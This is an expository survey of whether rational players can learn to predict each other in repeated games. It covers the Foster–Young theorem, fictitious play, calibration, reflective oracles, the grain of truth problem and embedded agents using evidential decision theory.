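| Row lays heads | Col buys Row an ice cream cone | Row buys Col a coke |
| Row lays tails | Row buys Col a bag of chips | Col buys Row a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose for now that they care only about today's prize. In the first ten rounds, Col has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. If Row expects tails next, she will lay tails. But if Col predicts her well, he will foresee this and lay heads, so her prediction will be wrong. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

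A rational player randomises only if he is exactly indifferent. Suppose that after these ten rounds, Col thinks Row will lay heads with probability 0.127. If u stands for his utility, he is indifferent only if

0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake).

There is no reason for Col's tastes to satisfy this equation. For example, if his utilities are −1 for buying the cone, 1 for the chips, 1.3 for the coke and −1.1 for buying the shake, he is indifferent only when he thinks Row will lay heads with probability 21/44.

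His prediction depends on his starting beliefs and the moves so far. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many series of moves could have occurred, so he could have reached only finitely many predictions. If his utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these predictions makes him exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true of Row. So in every round, at least one of them makes a bad prediction. James Jordan first used this kind of argument in 1993, to show that players who care only about the current round can't learn to play a mixed equilibrium.

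### What Foster and Young proved

Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about the future. Let qₜ be the probability with which Col actually intends to lay heads in round t, and pₜ Row's forecast of it. Row learns to predict Col if, with probability 1, her average squared error

[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p_T − q_T)²] / T

approaches 0 as the number of rounds T grows. She may still make bad forecasts, as long as they become rare. But if she always forecasts 1/2 while Col always decides firmly on one side, her average error stays at 1/4.

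The theorem has these conditions:

- The game has two players with finitely many actions. It is zero-sum, and every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability.
- Before the first round, chance changes each payoff by a small amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs.
- The players are perfectly rational, give less weight to later rounds, and learn about each other only from the moves they see.

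If λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The players can't avoid the theorem's conclusion by choosing different prior beliefs or a different way of learning, even one that doesn't use Bayes' rule. The theorem also holds for any degree of patience, as long as the players give later rounds less weight than earlier ones.

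The proof is harder when players are patient, because a patient player may accept a loss now to influence what happens later. Foster and Young first show that if both players predict well, neither can expect to gain much more than zero. Suppose Row were almost sure to lay heads in some round. Col could foresee this, win that round and toss a fair coin in every later one, which would give him more than he expects to get. So both players must randomise, and by the same reasoning they must do so for many rounds in a row. Row must then be indifferent between laying heads throughout this period and laying tails throughout. If the period is long enough and we hold her other tastes fixed, she is indifferent for at most one value of her payoffs from heads, which has probability zero.

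The result is weaker in other finite games. If normally distributed random amounts are added to the payoffs, prediction fails with positive probability, but not with certainty.

### Must a good forecast match what the opponent intends?

Foster and Young's theorem seems to conflict with a corollary of Kalai and Lehrer's. Suppose players don't know each other's payoffs, but are in an equilibrium that allows for this uncertainty. According to Kalai and Lehrer, they eventually play an equilibrium of the real game, as if they knew the payoffs.

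*Belief Learning* explains that players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give the true payoffs a positive probability. When payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, each exact set of payoffs has probability zero. The players then keep learning about each other's payoffs, but never enough to predict which side of the coin the other will choose next. Col's choice may follow from his exact payoffs and still look random to Row. Play may also look like an equilibrium to an outsider who knows the payoffs but not the strategies.

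*The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that in games with such uncertainty we should ask whether the players' beliefs, rather than their actual strategies, are in equilibrium. On this view, Row's forecast of roughly 1/2 is not a failure, because nobody with her information could do better. This seems fair to Row, but it changes the standard of success and does not refute the theorem, since she still doesn't know what Col is about to do and he does.

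### Beliefs about how an opponent decides

Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, found a similar conflict in games played only once. He considered players who have beliefs about each other's actions and decision rules. A decision rule specifies what a player would do for each set of beliefs they might have.

Zambrano's first example is a market with two firms, run by Row and Col. For a numerical illustration, suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If Row expects Col to make y units, her best output is (12 − y)/2. If each thinks the other will make a fixed amount regardless of the other's beliefs, both are wrong, because each chooses an output based on beliefs. Now suppose Row thinks that Col's output depends on how much he expects her to make. Her best output then depends on what she thinks he expects, so she is using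 a more complicated rule than any she thinks he might use.

He proved that this happens whenever neither player has an action that is a best reply to everything the other might do. A set of decision rules can't contain a rational rule if it meets two conditions. The first is that the set is diverse, with simple variants of every rule and enough types of each player. The second is that inference is possible, which means that for any two rules, one player could have beliefs that correctly predict, with high probability, at least one choice the other might make. So if the players are certain that these conditions hold, each is certain that the other is not using a rational rule, even if both are.

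This is compatible with Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium. If both firms make 4 units and each is sure that the other will, they are in equilibrium and their predictions are correct. But each may still wrongly think the other would make 4 units whatever the other believed. Zambrano says players reach such an equilibrium "by accident". The mistake has no effect until somebody's beliefs change. If Row convinces Col that she will make 6 units, for example, she will expect him to stay at 4, but he will cut his output to 3.

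The diversity condition requires each player's types to match one to one with the combinations of a rule and a type for the other player. If both players have several rules, this is possible only with infinitely many types. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to small models such as the four-type model of Holmes and Moriarty.

### What players can achieve without exact rationality

Average play can look like an equilibrium even if nobody predicts well. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player forecasts the other's next move by combining an initial guess with how often the other has made each move so far. After t rounds, the observed frequency has a weight of t/(t + k) and the initial guess has the rest, where k is larger for a player who trusts the guess more. Each player then makes the best reply to the forecast. In matching pennies, each player's share of heads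 approaches 50%, as in equilibrium.

The sequence of individual coins does not resemble equilibrium play. Suppose k is 3.5, Row initially expects tails with probability 4/7, and Col expects heads with probability 4/7. Col then lays tails once, heads five times, tails nine times and heads thirteen times, and the runs keep getting longer. Row never notices the pattern because she treats his past coins as tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. Fictitious play therefore produces the right averages without an accurate model of the opponent. In some games with more than two actions, even the averages never converge.

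Players can predict each other better if they accept replies that are slightly worse than the best. Foster and Young's proof relies on players who randomise only when exactly indifferent. But if Row expects heads with probability 0.51, tossing a fair coin lowers her expected payoff by only 0.02 compared with playing heads. If both players randomise whenever they are this close to indifferent, their forecasts of about 1/2 can be nearly correct. According to *Belief Learning*, a version of fictitious play with nearly optimal replies approaches an approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

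*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) combines nearly optimal replies with a different way of learning. Each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, often tests it against recent moves, and adopts a new one when it fails. The Row who thought Col was tossing a coin would have dropped that idea after a long enough run of tails. Such players can stay close to equilibrium most of the time. But they don't follow Bayes' rule, since they may adopt a hypothesis they had previously given zero probability. They may also reject a correct hypothesis by bad luck and have to search again.

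Another approach requires only that forecasts be calibrated. Row's forecasts are calibrated if, among the rounds in which she gives heads a probability of 70%, Col lays heads 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that if players make best replies to calibrated forecasts, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate as if they were following a shared signal, such as a traffic light. This result is weaker than reaching a Nash equilibrium. Calibration is also a weak standard for prediction. If Col alternates heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated but misses the pattern.

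*Learning with Hazy Beliefs* shows that players can make exact best replies to their beliefs and still predict well if those beliefs have a small random component. In any finite game, such players learn to play as close to a Nash equilibrium as we like. When Row is nearly indifferent between heads and tails, a small change in her beliefs can tip her from one to the other, so her choices look like coin tosses to Col. But she no longer bases her beliefs only on what she has seen.

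Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied learning rules that have limited memory and don't depend directly on the opponent's payoffs. They found that every such rule fails in some games, where play never settles into equilibrium.

More recent proposals change what players can believe or compute. An AI Alignment Forum post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution. This theory lets a player hold partial models of an opponent, such as "he lays heads in every even round", without assigning probabilities to the odd rounds. Wyeth and colleagues keep ordinary probabilities and exact best replies, but let the players' programs consult a hypothetical device. This satisfies the grain of truth condition for a set of strategies that includes every computable one.

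## Can consistent mutual prediction be constructed?

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a forum post, describes two developers who each build an AI agent to act for them. Even if both developers want the same fair outcome, their agents may be set up for different equilibria or start with conflicting beliefs about each other. A commenter replied that an agent with a full Bayesian belief about its partner wouldn't have these problems, but that two agents can't both have one. If A has a belief about everything in B, including B's belief about A, then A has a belief about itself, which the commenter thought was impossible.

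Another commenter answered that game theorists avoid this by giving both agents beliefs about a shared set of possible worlds. Each world specifies the outside facts and what both agents think, much as types do in Harsanyi's models. The objector later changed the claim to "usually impossible."

Types show that such beliefs are consistent, but not how an agent could work them out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can't store a detailed model of a world that contains it. This is less of a problem when a program models only itself. Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own text, and a short text can determine an endless series of moves. The diagonal argument is a bigger obstacle, because a program that could always predict its own next move could use the prediction to do the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

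### An oracle that may answer at random

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this obstacle with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The programs can also toss coins, so each of their possible outputs has a probability. A query names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program lays heads on that input with probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, state the rules for the answer:

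- If the program lays heads with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it lays tails with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The last rule applies if the probability of heads is exactly p. It can also apply if the program sometimes runs forever, because the probabilities of heads and tails then add up to less than 1.

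Suppose a program is written to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting heads is greater than 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs heads with probability 1 − a.

1. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes. Then a would be 1, and the program would never lay heads.
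2. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no. Then a would be 0, and the program would always lay heads.
3. So 1 − a is exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer this query at random, and it does so with equal probabilities.

A device that could not randomize would be wrong whether it answered yes or no. If the program's query used 0.7 instead of 1/2, then by the same reasoning the oracle would answer yes 30% of the time and the program would lay heads 70% of the time.

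A program can narrow down its own probability of heads by querying the oracle with successive values of p, but it can never determine the exact value. It therefore can't identify the queries that the oracle answers at random and treat them differently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point argument to prove that the answers to all possible queries can be consistent at once.

### How the oracle produces an equilibrium

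Holmes and Moriarty never reached a decision when each simulated the other. With a reflective oracle, each can ask about the other's program without running it. Given the utilities in the train chase, their best replies are as follows:

- Moriarty goes to Dover if Holmes goes there with probability greater than 0.4. Otherwise he stops at Canterbury.
- Holmes leaves at Canterbury if Moriarty goes to Dover with probability greater than 0.6. Otherwise he goes to Dover.

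If Holmes went to Dover with probability above 0.4, Moriarty would always go there, so Holmes would always get off at Canterbury, which is a contradiction. If the probability were below 0.4, Moriarty would always get off at Canterbury, so Holmes would always go to Dover, which is also a contradiction. So Holmes goes to Dover with probability exactly 0.4, and by the same reasoning Moriarty goes there with probability exactly 0.6.

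These are the equilibrium strategies, but neither man has to choose the odds. Each asks the oracle a question and makes the best reply to its answer, and the oracle's answers are consistent only if they produce these odds. This explains why Holmes would mix his choices in the right proportions, which the usual account of equilibrium does not.

The method extends to other games. Suppose Row has scaled her utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and actions a and b have expected utilities U(a) and U(b). She writes a program that outputs heads with probability ½(U(a) − U(b) + 1), then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. She chooses a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. Prasad's result shows that no ordinary program can always make this comparison, but the oracle always answers. If the utilities are equal, either action is a best reply.

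Wyeth and colleagues used this method to prove that every game with computable rules has a Nash equilibrium that programs with a reflective oracle can play. The equilibrium strategies remain best replies to each other even after moves that the players would never make.

### A belief that belongs to its own set

Players who have to learn each other's strategies need a large set of strategies that contains their own best replies. Small sets easily fail to contain them. Leike and colleagues note that if tit for tat is added to the set of grim triggers, the set no longer contains the best reply.

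Their solution is the set of all strategies that a program can follow if it can toss coins and consult one particular reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. Row's prior has to give every strategy in the set a positive probability, and the set also has to contain her best reply to that prior.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary programs can't meet both requirements. A program can't list exactly the computable strategies, because it can't determine which programs always finish. It can list all programs, including those that don't finish, but then no program can calculate their combined forecast to a known accuracy. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle, such as one that solves the halting problem, enlarges the set of strategies, but the best predictor for the larger set still falls outside it.

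A reflective oracle solves this problem. Wyeth and colleagues require the oracle's answers for each program and input to switch from yes to no at a single value of p. If the program never finishes, this value is used as its probability of heads, so every program on the list defines a complete strategy. Row can give the first program a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. A program with the oracle can calculate the weighted average of their forecasts, so this average is also a strategy in the set. Her best reply to it is in the set too, because she can find it by comparing actions as before.

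If Col does the same, each player assigns positive probability to what the other actually does. Wyeth and colleagues also constructed an agent that doesn't know its own strategy and uses such a mixture to predict its future moves instead of planning them. So an agent with the oracle can have a Bayesian belief about itself, contrary to the forum objection.

### Known and unknown games

Suppose Row and Col repeat a game forever. Each knows the rules and their own payoffs, uses the mixture as a belief about the other, and always makes an exact best reply. Wyeth and colleagues combined their construction with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to prove that, from some round on, play is as close as we like to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually play heads about half the time, in an order that neither can predict. They don't intend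 to randomise, but when a player is indifferent, the oracle's answer decides which side they play.

Leike and colleagues had already studied players who don't know what game they are in, may not even know that other players exist, and have to learn everything from what they observe. A player who always makes the best reply to her beliefs can then fail to learn, even if her prior contains a grain of truth. If she believes that an unfamiliar action might ruin her for good, she never tries it and never finds out that it is harmless.

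Thompson sampling solves this problem by making players explore:

1. The player picks one hypothesis about the world at random, using her current beliefs as the probabilities.
2. For a while, she acts as if that hypothesis were certainly true.
3. She updates her beliefs and picks again.

If all the players do this, for any margin of error, the probability that a given player's strategy is a best reply within that margin approaches 1. The players need no prior knowledge of the game beyond the assumption that a program with the oracle could run it.

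The drawback is that these players no longer maximise their expected utility, since they sometimes act on hypotheses they think are probably false. The standard of success is also lenient. A player meets it if she does nearly as well as possible from now on, given what has already happened, even if she has ruined herself by exploring.

### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

The set of strategies built from a reflective oracle meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity, which requires every randomised strategy to have an approximate deterministic counterpart.

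Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. It uses a numbered list of all the programs that can use the oracle. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether program t would play heads with probability greater than 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any strategy in the set that never randomises has some number s, and in round s this contrary strategy is certain to play the other side. The contrary strategy is also on the list, and in the round matching its own number it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, so the oracle answers at random.

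Nachbar's proof needs purity because, without it, Row's only best replies in the set may be randomised, and an evil twin can't reliably beat those.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can calculate. There are only countably many of these, and the theorem requires payoffs to be drawn at random from a continuous range, so the probability of drawing one is zero. Players can still keep their payoffs secret. The oracle determines how programs that never finish are treated, so it also affects the players' exact beliefs, enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

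So the two theorems are about different kinds of players. If people's tastes vary continuously, Foster and Young's conclusion holds. But no finite record of someone's choices could show whether how much they like ice cream is a computable number, so it is hard to say which theorem describes real people.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

The players so far have beliefs about the rest of the world and choose their own actions separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including what the agent itself will do. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it observes, so its actions can be evidence about other agents.

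In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If Row knows that Col is her copy, she expects him to do whatever she does, so she cooperates, as Dai's updateless agent does. Dai's agent works from the programs' text, but the agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't need to see any code, and similarity can be a matter of degree.

For example, with the payoffs used earlier, suppose Row assigns probability s to Col being her copy and 1 − s to Col being an unrelated player who cooperates half the time. Before she decides, she thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

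- If she cooperates, Col cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)/2, so her expected utility is 1 + s.
- If she defects, Col cooperates with probability (1 − s)/2, so her expected utility is 2 − s.

She therefore cooperates if s is above 1/2. An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence expects Col to cooperate half the time whatever it does, so it defects.

Row's reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Causal decision theorists would object that Row's choice can't change Col's, and that she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he does. Meulemans and colleagues agree that there is no causal link. In each universe that Row considers, the two players choose independently given the past, and her action is only evidence about which universe she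 is in.

They use evidential decision theory partly because it opens new ways to cooperate. This is a reason to build agents that use it, but doesn't show that cooperation is rational. They also cite arguments that causal decision theory can lead a person to make inconsistent choices over time. Their practical reason is that AI models that predict actions and observations together estimate the conditional probabilities evidential decision theory uses.

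Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior that favours simple universes always links an agent's own policy to its environment. For example, if a program takes 1,000 bits to write down, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives a universe with two copies a much higher probability than it gives any particular universe with two unrelated programs. But there are far more universes with unrelated programs, so this doesn't mean that Row should expect to meet her copy.

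Analysing these agents requires new kinds of equilibrium, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent makes the best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to others' actions. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's reply is best given the similarities that actually exist between the agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

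The difference matters because a false belief can support cooperation. Row may cooperate only because she thinks Col would defect if she did. She may never find out that he is an unrelated program that would have cooperated anyway.

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to these agents to satisfy the grain of truth condition. They also propose an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and prove that it exists. This predictor's hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor. It replaces the oracle, but the agents still share a common device.

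### Why must everyone use the same oracle?

In the deer hunt with prizes of $3, $2 and $1, a hunter should go for the deer if her partner does so with probability greater than 1/2. If each hunter asks a reflective oracle whether the other meets this threshold, the oracle can consistently answer yes to both or no to both. Hunters who share an oracle therefore choose the same animal. But two valid oracles can give opposite answers. If hers answers yes and his answers no, she goes for the deer and he takes hares, a mismatch that could also happen if they had guessed. Predictions match partly because a shared oracle selects an equilibrium for everyone who uses it.

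Players with different oracles may not be able to learn from experience either. Wyeth and colleagues note that a suitable reflective oracle can make any pattern of behaviour computable. Whatever method Row uses to forecast Col's coins, some strategy for Col makes her forecasts wrong in every round, so some oracle would let him follow that strategy.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Row does not need Col to use the oracle if his strategy is computable, since her set then includes it. But to make exact best replies to beliefs like hers, Col needs an oracle too.

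The developers in the forum post could try to solve this problem by agreement. The post suggests that full coordination on how the agents learn and choose may be unrealistic, but that developers might at least agree on how their agents will form common beliefs in dangerous situations.

For example, suppose one agent threatens another, and the target loses 10 by giving in or 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener is committed to carrying it out. Suppose the target puts this chance at 5%, but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 20%. The threatener commits itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If the threatener had known the target's estimate was 5%, it would have foreseen the refusal and made no commitment.

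### Can a real agent approximate the oracle?

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach it by successive guesses. At step k, their program assigns probabilities to the answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether any answer breaks the rules. It then tries to extend the answers consistently to more queries, with greater precision.

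The guesses eventually get as close to the oracle as we like, but we can't tell when they are close enough. An answer that has stayed the same for a million steps may still change. The strategies in the convergence theorem for unknown games are limit-computable in the same sense.

A real agent eventually has to stop guessing and act. It is then an ordinary program that always finishes, so Contrary can beat it at matching pennies. Two agents that stop at different steps may also use different answers, even if they run the same search for the same oracle. The theorems apply to agents with the exact oracle and don't establish how well agents with an approximation would predict each other.

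### Opponents who follow a rule only some of the time

Kusum asked what happens if no program with the oracle could produce some of the opponent's behaviour. Suppose that in every even round Col lays the same side as in the round before, but his coins in the odd rounds follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had already shown that Solomonoff induction, a standard ideal predictor, can fail to learn the simple even-round rule if somebody uses its forecasts to choose the coins in the odd rounds.

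Kusum proved that the reflective version does learn it. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule in even rounds and copies the predictor's own forecasts in odd rounds. Because the predictor belongs to its own set, this hypothesis does too, and so has a positive weight. That weight limits how far the predictor can fall behind the hypothesis in total, and the predictor can fall behind only in even rounds. On average, its forecast misses the rule by more than 0.1 in at most about 35(K + C) rounds, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

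Row can therefore learn part of Col's behaviour even if Col uses another oracle for the rest. The theorem also covers rules that specify only a range for the probability of heads, such as "between 60% and 80% after two tails". But it concerns forecasts and doesn't show that players who act on those forecasts reach an equilibrium. The predictor still needs an exact reflective oracle of its own.
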